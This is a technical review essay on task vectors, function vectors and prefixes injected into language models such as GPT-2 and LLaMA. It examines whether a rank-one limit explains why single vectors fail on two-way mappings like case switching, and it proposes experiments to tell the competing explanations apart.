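In LLaMA 7B, the injected vector keeps most of the full prompt's score on two tasks. When the task is to repeat a capital letter, the full prompt scores 100% and the vector 98%. On antonyms, the scores are 83% and 73%. Dong and colleagues expected both exceptions because of Proposition 4.

However, neither task requires the model to choose a direction. The inverse of copying is copying, and the inverse of "give the opposite" is "give the opposite", so one instruction covers every query. Injection's success on both tasks would therefore be just as unsurprising if the vector only labeled the task.

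Other evidence also suggests that injecting a single vector works well for antonyms. Hendel and colleagues had already found this, and Yanaka and Yamamoto found that both task vectors and function vectors worked well for antonyms in their models, about as well as for picking out a negating word. The results in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* suggest the opposite.

### A trained replacement for the prompt

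Jhingran studies which tasks a model can "amortize", meaning that it reads the demonstrations once instead of with every query. A static representation, such as an ordinary task vector, stays the same for every query. The preprint concludes that static representations, "extracted or learned, hit a provable rank ceiling on linguistic bijections".

Jhingran's preprint has no theorem of its own. Jhingran takes the proof and its assumptions from Dong and colleagues, and describes it as showing that a static vector must fail on word-level mappings such as inflection and translation. But in Dong and colleagues' experiments, a single vector changed present-tense verbs to past tense 91% of the time, and failed when one task required mapping words in both directions.

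Jhingran tested nine tasks, all one-way. Eight of them are four grammatical mappings in both directions, with "go → went" and "went → go" as separate tasks that have separate demonstrations. The ninth is antonyms. The word pairs come from the same collection Dong and colleagues used, restricted to single-token words, and each task has between 46 and 856 pairs.

All the experiments use two old and fairly small models, GPT-2-large with 812 million parameters and GPT-2-XL with 1.5 billion. Jhingran leaves the weights of both models unchanged and compares three substitutes for a ten-demonstration prompt:

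- An extracted task vector, made by the method of Hendel and colleagues, with a search for the best layer.
- A learned static vector for each task. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in the vector until the model gives the right answers. The method comes from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, a paper at ICLR 2026 which reports that learned vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers.
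- A small network that computes a different vector for each query, which Jhingran calls a manifold-conditioned transform.

The transform is the preprint's main proposal. It works like this:

1. Run each of the ten demonstrations through the model and keep the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer.
2. Summarize these ten hidden states by their average, the eight main directions in which they vary, and the amount of variation in each direction. This happens once per task.
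3. Run the model on the query, such as "go →", and take the hidden state of the last token at the same layer.
4. Feed this hidden state and the summary into the small network, which has 2.6 million parameters. Add its output to the hidden state, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

To train the transform, Jhingran repeatedly picks a task, ten demonstrations and eight queries, and adjusts the small network to make the correct answers more likely. One network learns all nine tasks. After training, a query uses two or three tokens, compared with 42 to 50 for a prompt with ten demonstrations.

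Testing tasks in both directions can leak test answers into training, because a model trained on "went → go" has in effect seen the answer to "go →". Jhingran found that an ordinary random split would put 55–79% of one direction's test pairs in the other direction's training data. The main experiments avoid this by assigning both directions of each pair to either training or testing.

### Learned vectors and the supposed ceiling

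These accuracies are averages over three training runs, measured on pairs not used to train the vectors or the transform. The preprint gives learned-vector scores only for GPT-2-large.

| Task | Learned vector, large | Transform, large | Prompt, large | Transform, XL | Prompt, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Present to past | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
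| Present to past participle | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Singular to plural | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| "-ing" form to present | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Past to present | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Past participle to present | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Plural to singular | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Antonyms | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

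Extracted task vectors scored 10% or less on every task, while learned ones did far better. In GPT-2-large, learned vectors averaged 58% over the nine tasks, the same as the full prompt, and beat it on all four tasks that turn an inflected word back into its basic form.

This is hard to reconcile with a provable ceiling on these tasks. A strictly rank-one mapping allows only two different answers, but with a learned vector injected, GPT-2 gave the correct "-ing" form for 82% of unseen verbs, each of which has a different answer. Most of the knowledge about verbs must come from GPT-2's weights, and the vector needs to do little more than retrieve it.

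The proof assumes that the query can't pass directly into the answer, so it doesn't cover Jhingran's kind of injection, which adds the learned vector to a hidden state that already contains information about the query.

The transform did better than the learned vector on seven of the nine tasks, with an average of 70%. Jhingran attributes the difference to the limits of a static vector, noting that the learned vectors' training error never fell below 2.1, while the transform's reached 0.31. One would expect this if a query-dependent edit can escape the rank limit. But the transform also has 2.6 million adjustable numbers, while a learned vector has only as many as one hidden state. A fair test of the rank explanation would need a static method with similar capacity.

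The near-total failure of extracted vectors also needs an explanation other than rank. Injecting one-way vectors worked well for the same kinds of task in LLaMA 7B, so Jhingran's statement that scaling doesn't rescue static vectors doesn't hold for larger models. That statement was based on two sizes of GPT-2. GPT-2 can use a fixed vector, since learned ones work in it.

An older paper, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), supports the same point with a vector from the model's own computation. It took the output of a feed-forward network in GPT2-Medium, a smaller model in the same family, and used it to replace feed-forward outputs in other prompts. The replacement had no real effect in about a fifth of the past-tense cases and in only 4–5% of the capitalization cases. These figures don't translate directly into accuracy, because having no real effect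 was the most common error but not the only one. Still, they suggest that Jhingran's extracted vectors failed because of where they came from or how they were injected.

### Rules and pairings

The preprint's title refers to a distinction between two kinds of task, rules and pairings. Jhingran defines a rule as an operation that speakers can apply to new words, such as adding "-ing" to a verb, and a pairing as an arbitrary link between two words that speakers have to memorize, such as "hot" and "cold". Jhingran claims that only rules can move out of the prompt.

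The evidence on rules is fairly strong but limited. In GPT-2-XL, the transform scored within nine points of the full prompt on all four word-inflection tasks and beat it on one. In GPT-2-large, it scored well below the full prompt on plurals, at 41% compared with 67%.

On the reverse tasks, the transform beat the prompt by 23 to 72 points. Jhingran concludes that GPT-2 can turn "went" into "go" but that ten demonstrations don't get it to do so, which seems right. But this is a weakness of GPT-2, not of demonstrations in general. With ten demonstrations, LLaMA 7B turned past tenses into present tenses 99% of the time, and an extracted vector achieved 96%. Jhingran acknowledges that better instructions might also narrow the gap in GPT-2.

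There is much less evidence on pairings, because antonyms are the only pairing task in the main comparison. Both the learned vector and the transform reached 30–42% on antonyms, roughly half the full prompt's accuracy. Training the transform on antonyms alone, with a network twice as wide and twice as many episodes, raised its accuracy only from 35% to 36%. Jhingran takes this as proof that the plateau is fundamental, and explains that the transform "cannot store a lookup table the model lacks".

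But GPT-2-XL must already have the antonym pairs in its weights, since it gives the right antonym 80% of the time after ten demonstrations of other antonyms. The transform fails to retrieve them. A wider network and more episodes might not help with that, because neither adds pairs to the 160 in the collection.

Translation also relies on memorized pairs, but Jhingran's figures for it don't follow the pattern. In a separate run on GPT-2-XL, the transform scored 22% on French to English and the full prompt scored 27%, so the transform kept about four-fifths of the prompt's accuracy instead of half. This is weak evidence because both scores are low. In larger models, single vectors handle memorized pairs well. LLaMA 7B translated English into French slightly better with an injected vector than with the full prompt, and LLaMA 13B named capital cities almost as well with the vector as with the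 prompt.

The tasks that count as rules also contain memorized pairs. Dong and colleagues illustrate their past-tense task with "go → went", which no general rule produces. Comparing regular and irregular verbs within one task would test the distinction directly, but Jhingran's preprint doesn't report this comparison.

Jhingran describes the boundary between rules and pairings as "the functional, linguistic face of the rank-limitation theorem", but the order of difficulty is reversed between the two sets of results. Dong and colleagues predicted that antonyms would be an exception to the limit, and found that a single vector works well on them but fails on two-way inflection. Jhingran found that antonyms are the hardest task and that inflection is easy, though only in one direction at a time.

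### What the transform takes from the demonstrations

The transform takes demonstrations as input but doesn't learn new tasks from them. When Jhingran trained it on three tasks and then gave it demonstrations of a fourth, its accuracy was between 0% and 3%. An ordinary prompt doesn't have this restriction, so the transform can replace the prompt only for tasks it was trained on.

What it takes from the demonstrations is the identity of the task. With a summary of the wrong task's demonstrations, accuracy fell to 6% or less. Without any summary, a version of the transform scored 32% on the "-ing" form and 40% on the past tense. Both tasks start from present-tense verbs, so a network that sees only the query can't know which one to do. Jhingran calls the summary a fingerprint, and a crude one is enough. Two directions of variation worked as well as eight or 32. (These numbers describe how detailed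 the summary is and have nothing to do with the rank of the mapping.)

Since the transform only has to identify a familiar task, it also needs fewer demonstrations. With three demonstrations, it scored 81% on the "-ing" form, while an ordinary prompt with the same number scored 59%. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the transform, but in ordinary prompts on antonyms, changing the order made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to 23 points. Jhingran ran these checks before introducing the stricter split between training and test pairs. According to the preprint, the resulting leak affected at most 12% of the antonym test pairs.

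Accuracy also depended on the depth of the edit. On the "-ing" form in GPT-2-large, it was 86% at layer 12, 88% at layer 18, 80% at layer 24 and 57% at layer 30. Editing a third of the way up the network worked almost as well as editing in the middle, although Jhingran concludes that the middle is the only viable place.

In a two-way task, the query shows which direction to take. For example, "went" is in the past tense, so the answer is "go". The transform depends on the query, so it might be able to switch direction where a static vector can't. Jhingran's experiments don't address this, because they treat each direction as a separate task with its own learned vector. A much more direct test of the claim in the preprint's conclusion would be to train one static vector on case switching and compare it with a transform trained on the same letters.

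## Is rank the right explanation of the failures?

Rank is probably not the main reason injected vectors fail on two-way tasks. The rank limit, taken literally, also rules out most of what injected vectors do well. Looser versions of the limit allow those successes but no longer predict the failures. The results fit at least as well with the simpler idea that the vector selects a mapping the model already knows, and that in a two-way task it selects only one of the two directions.

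### What the literal limit forbids

A model that relied on a rank-one estimate alone could give only two different answers. On a task with 26 letters, it would be right for at most two of them, or 8%. But Dong and colleagues measured 91% accuracy when they injected a vector for capitalizing letters into LLaMA 7B.

The same arithmetic rules out copying 26 capital letters, yet the injected vector scored 98% on that task, which the paper treats as an exception to the limit. Even on case switching, the clearest failure, the injected vector scored higher than the limit allows. The task has 52 queries, each with a different answer, so a model limited to two answers could score no more than 4%, while the injected vector scored 55%.

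Sequences are no easier for a rank-one matrix. If W sends "a" to "b", "b" to "c" and "c" to "d", the vectors for "b", "c" and "d" are all outputs of W, so they must lie on one line. Yet with a single injected vector, LLaMA 13B averaged 86% on six tasks that included next letter and previous letter. It must have averaged at least 58% on these two, even if it made no mistakes on the other four.

So the literal rank limit doesn't hold for language models. A weaker version might still explain why two-way tasks fail, but it would also have to allow one-way tasks to succeed.

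### Letting the query into the answer

One way to allow for them is to suppose that the model adds something to the query instead of building the answer from the vector alone. The toy model can't do this, but a language model can, since its later layers can still use the query after an injection. The answer could then be x + Ŵx, and such answers don't all lie on one line.

This rescues the one-way tasks, but it rescues case switching too. Suppose four letters have the following vectors, where the first two coordinates identify the letter and the third gives its case:

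a = (1, 0, 1), A = (1, 0, −1), b = (0, 1, 1), B = (0, 1, −1)

Let Ŵ be the rank-one matrix that multiplies the third coordinate by −2 and sets the other two to zero. Adding Ŵx to x turns a third coordinate of 1 into −1, and −1 into 1, so every letter switches case. Ŵ has rank one however many letters there are. No rank-one matrix alone can swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), but that swap is also the identity plus a rank-one matrix.

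Dong and colleagues don't discuss this construction, which assumes that the model represents case in the same way for every letter. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* provides some evidence for that assumption. A single vector for capitalizing promoted the capitalized form of almost every test word, although that form already ranked around fifth among the model's candidates. If the model can add to the query and represents case this way, rank isn't what stops one vector from switching case.

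Averaging could still cause the failure. If there are equally many demonstrations in each direction and all have the same positive weight, the third coordinates cancel in both the blended input and the blended output, so the vector has no information about case. Giving negative weights to the demonstrations that start from capitals would keep that information without changing the vector's rank, so the failure would come from how the model combines the demonstrations rather than from rank.

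### Nonlinear layers

Another reply to the objection is that real transformers aren't linear. Softmax attention and feed-forward networks could turn one injected vector into 26 different capital letters, depending on the query.

Todd and colleagues have evidence that the later layers do essential work of this kind. Their function vectors had the most effect in the early and middle layers and almost none from about two-thirds of the way up, with the sharpest drop in the largest models. They argue that if the vector only shifted the answer in some direction, it should work equally well near the top, because the hidden state carries additions upward. They conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the middle layers. The drop might also occur because attention heads still have to fetch the query after the injection. Under either explanation, the vector doesn't contain a finished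 mapping.

But if nonlinear layers can produce 26 capitals from one vector, they might also be able to switch the case of 52 letters. Proposition 4 doesn't apply to nonlinear mappings. This reply therefore explains why the one-way tasks succeed but not why the two-way tasks fail.

### Selecting a mapping the model already has

The third reply is that the mapping is already in the weights, and the vector only identifies which one to use. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, develop this idea as a two-stage process. In the first stage, task encoding, the model infers the task from the demonstrations. In the second, task decoding, it applies a procedure suited to that task. For a list of possible tasks, this amounts to

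P(answer | query, demonstrations) = sum over tasks of P(answer | query, task) × P(task | demonstrations)

The demonstrations affect only the last factor, the probability of each task.

To watch the two stages form, Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs. In each prompt, only four inputs affected the output, and they always formed one of four fixed, non-overlapping groups. A model that identifies the group can work out the coefficients from about four demonstrations, while one that doesn't may need as many as 16.

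Early in training, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped, and the model behaved as if it applied one general method to all 16 inputs. Then one group separated from the rest, and the model began to treat it as a four-input problem. By the end, all four groups had separated, and the model had an efficient procedure for each.

Han and colleagues then replaced the hidden states at layer 5 with the average hidden state for a chosen group. At the end of training, the average for the correct group reduced the error, and the average for any other group greatly increased it. Midway through training, when three groups still shared one cluster, exchanging averages among those three did little harm, but exchanging them with the fourth group did a lot of harm. An average over many prompts can identify the group but not the coefficients of the current prompt, so it works as a label that the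 later layers use to select what to do.

Han and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (a bent line) and quadratic regression. The model learned the first three, but its hidden states for these tasks overlapped heavily in the middle layers. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the model used many of the same heads for all three. They suggest that the model formed no separate task vectors because one procedure solved all three tasks.

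The evidence from language models is less direct. Han and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B six tasks of finding the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and six of applying a logical operation to a pair of five-digit binary numbers. They measured how well each task's hidden states were separated from the other tasks' by checking whether a hidden state's ten nearest neighbors mostly came from the same task. Injecting the average hidden state raised accuracy by up to 14% on well-separated tasks such as "noun" and AND, but by only about 2% on poorly separated ones such as "adjective", "preposition", XOR (which outputs 1 when two bits differ) and XNOR (which outputs 1 when they match).

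A vector can therefore be weak on a task that isn't two-way. Han and colleagues suggest that models encode AND and OR well because they are common in language. That doesn't easily explain why the models also did well on their negations, NAND and NOR, which are rare. A different reason might be that XOR and XNOR are the only two of the six operations that can't be computed by comparing a weighted sum of the two bits to a threshold. This is an inference from the pattern, and it wouldn't explain the trouble with adjectives and prepositions.

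A model can also encode a task clearly and still fail at it. Changing the prompt made the word-type tasks almost perfectly separable but raised their average accuracy only from 26% to 34%. On the binary tasks, retraining the first ten layers improved separation and raised accuracy from 26% to 90%. Retraining the last ten left separation unchanged but still raised accuracy to 66%. Han and colleagues note that a model can fail because it doesn't recognize the task or because it lacks a good procedure for it.

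Poor task recognition might explain some of the two-way failures, since even the full prompt hardly helps LLaMA 7B choose a direction between present and past tense. But the model gets every case-switching query right with ten demonstrations, so it must recognize that task. Perhaps it has no single procedure for switching case and instead uses the query to choose between capitalizing and lowercasing. Nobody has shown this directly, but it would explain why the model can do the task with a full prompt and still fail with a vector that specifies only one of the two procedures.

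### A fixed offset

Another possible explanation comes from older work on word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "France" and "Paris" is often close to that between "Italy" and "Rome", so adding one fixed vector to a country's vector can give roughly the vector for its capital. If an injected vector works like that, it can't do a two-way task, which requires both x + v = y and y + v = x. Together these give 2v = 0, so v is zero and x equals y. A three-step cycle fails too, because it requires 3v = 0.

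An offset and a rank limit both predict failure on case switching. On antonyms, an offset must fail, but the rank limit in Proposition 4 allows success if the two words have opposite vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that injected vectors produce antonyms with both addition and replacement, so a fixed offset can't be the general explanation. Todd and colleagues made this argument about antonyms to show that function vectors can't be simple offsets.

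Todd and colleagues also tested longer cycles. They made one function vector for "next item" and another for "previous item", using days, months and letters along with sequences that don't repeat, such as numbers. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". Without it, the model repeated the input in all three cases. With the "previous item" vector, it answered "Monday" with "Sunday" and "January" with "December". Each vector clearly raised accuracy on its whole task in all the models they tested, but they don't report accuracy for the cyclic sequences alone.

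A rank-one matrix can't do this either. All the items in a cycle would have to be multiples of one vector, and each step would multiply them by the same number c. In a cycle of three, an item returns to its starting value after three steps, so c³ = 1. The only real solution is c = 1, which leaves every item unchanged. With c = −1, an item returns after two steps, so negation works for pairs but not for cycles of three or more different items. In principle, then, the days of the week are a harder case for the rank limit than case switching, yet a single function vector handles the examples correctly. One could exclude these results from the theory because a function vector is added to the query's hidden state, but then the theory would also have to allow the rank-one edit that switches case.

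Offsets may still play some part. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favored the same 100 most likely words as the original function vector. The substitutes scored 58% on capitals, compared with 83% for the original, but only 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%. Pushing the model toward words of the right kind seems to recover much of the original vector's performance on capitals, but almost none of it on antonyms.

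### Are antonyms opposite vectors?

Dong and colleagues assume that antonyms have opposite vectors, but neither they nor the other studies of antonym vectors discussed here test this.

A general reason to doubt it is that "hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same sentences, so a model that learns from text is likely to represent them similarly in most respects. For example, if "hot" were (1, 1) and "cold" were (1, −1), with the first coordinate for temperature and the second for the end of the scale, the vectors would be at right angles instead of opposite. Even if antonyms were exact opposites, negating many independent vectors would take a matrix of high rank.

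The assumption would be easy to check by taking the hidden states for a few hundred antonym pairs at the layers where injection works, subtracting the average over all words, and measuring the cosine similarity within each pair. The subtraction matters because hidden states often share a large component that makes all words look similar. Cosines near −1 would support the exception. If they were near zero or above, the rank account would not explain why antonyms succeed. The same measurement on pairs such as "a" and "A" would show whether antonyms are any more opposed than the pairs that fail.

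When Todd and colleagues decoded their antonym vector, the most likely words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". These suggest the general idea of reversal, as one might expect from a label for the task. They don't show how the model represents the antonyms themselves.

### The query that helped make the vector

In a two-way task, unlike a one-way task, the operation the model has to perform depends on the dummy query that ends the original prompt. If the demonstrations switch case and the dummy query is "x", the model has to capitalize. Since the last arrow can attend to the "x", its hidden state may represent "capitalize" instead of "switch case".

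Injecting that vector after "D" would then produce "D", the error Dong and colleagues describe. A vector from a prompt ending in "X" would produce the correct "d". The model would get the letter right every time and the case right about half the time. Copying and antonyms would be unaffected, because their dummy queries don't imply a direction. Dong and colleagues don't consider this explanation, but it fits all their main results without assuming anything about rank.

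The researchers' procedure makes this explanation plausible. They made the vectors from prompts drawn independently at random, then tested them on new prompts with new queries. They don't say which direction the dummy queries called for, or whether it matched the direction of the test queries. If they drew both directions equally often, the dummy and test directions would match about half the time. If a vector works only when they match, accuracy would be about half the one-way accuracy, as it is on average across the eight mappings.

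Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for the same task stay close together when the dummy query changes, which seems to count against this idea. But their tasks were one-way, so changing the dummy query never changed the direction of the task. They also found that blocking attention to the query worked poorly. This suggests that the query helps the arrow form a usable vector, although the blocking may have disrupted the model in other ways.

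Under the linear theory, by contrast, the choice of dummy query should make no difference, because the query has no weight in any arrow's sum (Proposition 3).

### Telling the explanations apart

A three-step task could use verbs, with demonstrations that turn the present into the past ("go → went"), the past into the participle ("sang → sung"), and the participle back into the present ("eaten → eat"). The table compares the predictions for this task with those for the others. Dong and colleagues make the first three predictions for the rank limit, and Todd and colleagues derive the offset's failure on antonyms and cycles. The other predictions are inferences. "Rank limit" here means Proposition 4 applied to each pair separately, because Proposition 4 taken literally predicts failure on all four tasks.

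| Explanation | Copying | Antonyms | Case switching | Verb cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank limit | Works | Works if antonyms are opposite vectors | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed offset | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored mapping | Works | Works | Fails unless the model has one procedure for both directions | Fails unless it has one procedure for all three steps |
| Direction of the dummy query | Works | Works | Right about half the time | Right about a third of the time |
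| Result in LLaMA 7B | 98% | 73% | 55% | Not tested |

The overall score on the verb cycle would be weak evidence, because a model guessing among the three steps would also be right about a third of the time. Sorting the results by dummy query would be more useful. On case switching, one could make half the vectors from lower-case dummy queries and half from capitals, then test each half on both kinds of letter. If the dummy query determines the direction of the switch, accuracy should be close to 100% when the dummy query and the test letter have the same case, and close to zero when they don't. Dong and colleagues could probably check this from their existing runs.

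The balance of the demonstrations also needs controlling, because ten chosen at random split evenly between the two directions only about a quarter of the time. Under an offset, the vector should follow the direction that most demonstrations show. A rank-one estimate with positive weights should do much the same, since it follows the direction with more weight. Using five demonstrations in each direction, in random order, would separate the effect of balance from the effect of the dummy query.

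One could test whether a stored mapping or a rank limit explains the failures by using relations that are the same in both directions, such as marriage. "Name the spouse" takes "Barack Obama" to "Michelle Obama" and vice versa, so one instruction covers every query, whereas countries and capitals need a different instruction for each direction. A rank-one matrix can't do either task, unless spouses happen to have opposite vectors. If a model knows both sets of facts well and a single vector works for spouses but fails for countries and capitals, the rank limit can't explain the difference. If the vector fails on both, the rank limit would be much harder to dismiss.

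## Is the limit in what one vector can hold or in how the model uses it?

The limit is mostly in how the model uses the vector. A hidden state in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 coordinates, enough to store every entry of a full-rank 64 × 64 matrix. The rank limit arises only if the model treats those coordinates as one demonstration, made up of an input and its output, and multiplies the two. A model that used the same coordinates as a list of answers would not have this limit.

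Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), describe a small transformer that does exactly this. Number the V words of its vocabulary from 1 to V, and let m(1) be the number of the word that should follow word 1. The vector is

s = (m(1)/V, m(2)/V, …, m(V)/V)

Given word 3, the transformer looks up the vector's third coordinate and outputs the word whose number it encodes. If the vocabulary is a, A, b, B, the vector for switching case is (2/4, 1/4, 4/4, 3/4), where 2/4 stands for word 2, and the vector for copying is (1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 4/4). One vector with a coordinate for each word can therefore convey any mapping between the words, in one direction or both. Switching the case of all 52 letters would take 52 coordinates.

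Petrov and colleagues chose this transformer's weights by hand, and they don't think trained models work this way. Language models are trained on tokens, which doesn't reward learning to read a lookup table out of a vector. But a freely chosen vector gives more control over a real model than a token does. When they prompted LLaMA 7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different completions. By adjusting a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

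### Nine tasks in one vector

The most direct test of capacity in ordinary language models comes from Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained one vector by backpropagation to make the right answers more likely. The vector replaced the hidden state of a placeholder token at an early layer. The prompt contained no instructions or demonstrations, so all the information about the tasks had to come from the vector.

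Ardoin and colleagues trained vectors on larger and larger random groups of tasks and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy didn't measurably fall with up to nine tasks, the most they tried. This held for both Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector has 4,096 coordinates, and Llama 3.2 1B, where the paper reports 1,024.

Each query at test time includes a task number, such as "Task 3: Italy", to tell the model which task to do. The numbers have no preset meaning, so the vector has to convey which task each of the nine numbers stands for. Many queries would be ambiguous without the number, because four tasks in the paper's collection start from a country and ask for its capital, country code, continent or currency.

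The antonym task is the only one of the 11 in the collection that runs in both directions, and one instruction covers all its queries. None of the 11 requires the model to choose between a mapping and an inverse that differs from it, as case switching does. Ardoin and colleagues don't name the nine tasks they combined, but the collection includes English to French and French to English as separate tasks. If they drew the nine at random, the chance that they included both is about two-thirds. Even if they did, the task number would specify the direction, so the model wouldn't have to work it out from the word.

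Still, most two-way mappings require something similar. The vector has to convey two operations, and the query has to indicate which one to use, with a number in the nine-task test and with the letter's case in case switching. So a single vector is very unlikely to be too small for case switching. Whether the model can choose the operation without an explicit label is a separate question, which someone could test by applying the same training procedure to case switching.

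As Ardoin and colleagues point out, their test measures storage and use together, since accuracy also depends on whether the model can recover what the vector contains. A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, but a success requires both. All these tasks draw on knowledge in the model's weights, so the vector may need to store only labels for the nine tasks, which take up far less space than the mappings themselves. The description of the test also doesn't say whether the test words were new. If they weren't, the vector may have memorized some of the answers, in which case it would hold more information but summarize the tasks less well.

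The paper's main experiment is more directly relevant to the linear-combination account. Ardoin and colleagues compressed an instruction such as "Give me the capital city of a country I name" into a weighted sum of its tokens' hidden states from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, then injected the sum at layer 2. A small trained network chose the weights. On eight tasks, the model scored 85% with this vector, 87% with the full instruction and 34% with neither. On three tasks that the network hadn't seen in training, the model scored 63% with the vector and 95% with the instruction.

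This vector is a weighted sum, as a task vector should be under the linear-combination account. But it can't be a blend of demonstrations, because the instruction contains no country paired with its capital. So a language model can use an injected vector without treating it as an input paired with its output. The model could still treat vectors made from demonstrations differently.

### Training a vector for one task

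*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* applies similar training to one task at a time. It adds a vector θ to the hidden state of the last token in a bare query x, at a chosen layer, and uses gradient descent to minimize

−log p(y | x, θ)

where y is the correct answer. The lower this number, the more probable the model finds the right answer. Only θ changes during training.

The paper compares learned and extracted vectors on seven tasks: capital cities, antonyms, giving a word's first letter in uppercase, and four kinds of text classification. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, learned vectors averaged 83%, compared with 38% for extracted task vectors and 37% for function vectors. A prompt with eight demonstrations scored just under 80%. When the vector went into the fourth token of the query instead of the last, learned vectors still scored 78%, while extracted ones scored below 3%.

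The comparison somewhat favors learned vectors, because they were fitted to a training set and the middle layer may not be the best one for an extracted vector. But learned vectors did better at every layer the paper tried, including late layers where extracted vectors hardly work. Extracted vectors therefore score low because extraction doesn't find the much better vectors that exist, not because the hidden state lacks room or the model can't use a single vector.

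The antonym task is again the only one of the seven that runs in both directions, and none of the seven requires the model to choose a direction. The tasks behind Jhingran's claim that learned vectors can reach only limited performance on two-way mappings don't require that choice either, so we still don't know whether a better vector exists for switching case.

### An almost linear effect

The same paper also examines what happens to a learned vector on its way through the later layers. These layers are full of nonlinear steps, so the effect of the vector could be complicated and could differ from query to query. The paper proposes a much simpler description. If h is the final hidden state without the injection and h′ is the final hidden state with it, then

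h′ − h ≈ Mθ

where M is a single matrix for all queries. The test of this idea used SST-2, a collection of movie reviews that the model has to label "positive" or "negative":

1. Inject many slightly altered copies of the learned vector and record how each one shifts the final hidden state.
2. Fit the matrix M to these shifts.
3. Use M to construct a new vector that should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative", and scale it to the length of the learned vector.
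4. Inject the new vector and measure accuracy.

The constructed vector did about as well as the learned one at most layers. The paper then splits M into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors injected at early layers point in directions with no obvious relation to the task, and the layers that follow rotate them toward the label words. Vectors injected at late layers already point roughly toward the label words, and the remaining layers mostly change their length.

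The vector in step 3 conveys only that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", so the model must use the query to determine which one is correct. On this task, at least, a vector seems to work by indicating which answers are acceptable. A transfer test supports this. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second dataset with the same two labels, "true" and "false", but no more than 1.3% on any of the other five tasks.

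### What a fixed shift would mean for two-way tasks

If the shift is the same for every query, it has a consequence for two-way tasks that the paper doesn't discuss. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each word. Ignoring the normalization just before this step, a fixed shift adds a fixed amount to each word's score, whatever the query.

Suppose that the bare model tends to repeat its input. After "d →" it gives "d" a score of 5 and "D" a score of 3, and after "D →" it gives "D" a score of 5 and "d" a score of 3. The injected vector adds a bonus of p to "d" and q to "D". To switch case correctly in both directions, the model needs

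3 + q > 5 + p and 3 + p > 5 + q

The first condition requires q to exceed p by more than 2, and the second requires p to exceed q by more than 2, so no pair of bonuses works. A one-way task is easier, because a bonus of 4 for every capital letter raises "D" to 7 after "d →", ahead of "d" at 5. If the other capitals start near zero, they end up near 4, so the query still determines which capital scores highest.

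This reproduces the main pattern in Dong and colleagues' results, including that the model repeats the query when it gets the case wrong. The explanation doesn't involve rank, and a longer vector wouldn't help.

A fixed shift can't be the whole explanation, because it also predicts failure on antonyms. The two conditions are the same with "hot" and "cold" in place of "d" and "D", yet several studies have found that a single vector works on antonyms. Todd and colleagues' substitute vectors, which favored the same words as the original function vector, recovered almost none of its accuracy on that task. The vector's effect on antonyms must therefore depend on the query. The evidence for a fixed shift comes from one task with two possible answers, where the later layers have little to do. Measuring how much h′ − h varies between queries, on both antonyms and case switching, would show whether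 the model handles the two tasks differently.

### What an extra vector can change in attention

Related theory covers prefixes, trained vectors that the model attends to in addition to the prompt. A task vector placed in its own token, as in the toy model of Dong and colleagues, works in much the same way.

Petrov and colleagues worked out what such a vector can do within one attention layer. Suppose that a head at position i gives a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention to position j. If a prefix of one vector takes a share p, the head's attention to position j becomes

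(1 − p) × Aᵢⱼ

The prefix takes the same proportion of attention from all other positions, so a head that attended to one word twice as much as another still does, whatever the prefix contains. The prefix can only shift the head's output toward one fixed vector, as in the formula of He, Ma and colleagues.

Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training only a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. The head had learned to attend first to the smallest digits, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the largest.

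A prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-head model on four tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the prompt indicated the task, so the model picked one at random. With a prefix trained for one task, accuracy on that task rose to 90–98%. They conclude that the prefix selects among skills the model learned in training. In a deeper model, a ten-vector prefix could also combine two skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it couldn't teach the model to replace each digit with the number of times that digit appears, and accuracy on that task was 1%.

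Petrov and colleagues also used the counting task to compare a prefix of 12 vectors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a low-rank matrix to the model's weights. In a four-layer model, with the same number of trainable parameters for each method and LoRA restricted to rank-one changes in the feed-forward networks, the prefix scored 0% and LoRA scored 92%. Since rank-one changes were enough to teach the model the task, low rank can't explain the prefix's failure. The methods differ in where their trained parameters act. A rank-one change abᵀ adds a(b·h) to a layer's output, so its effect depends on the hidden state h at each position, and the nonlinear steps that follow can build on that.

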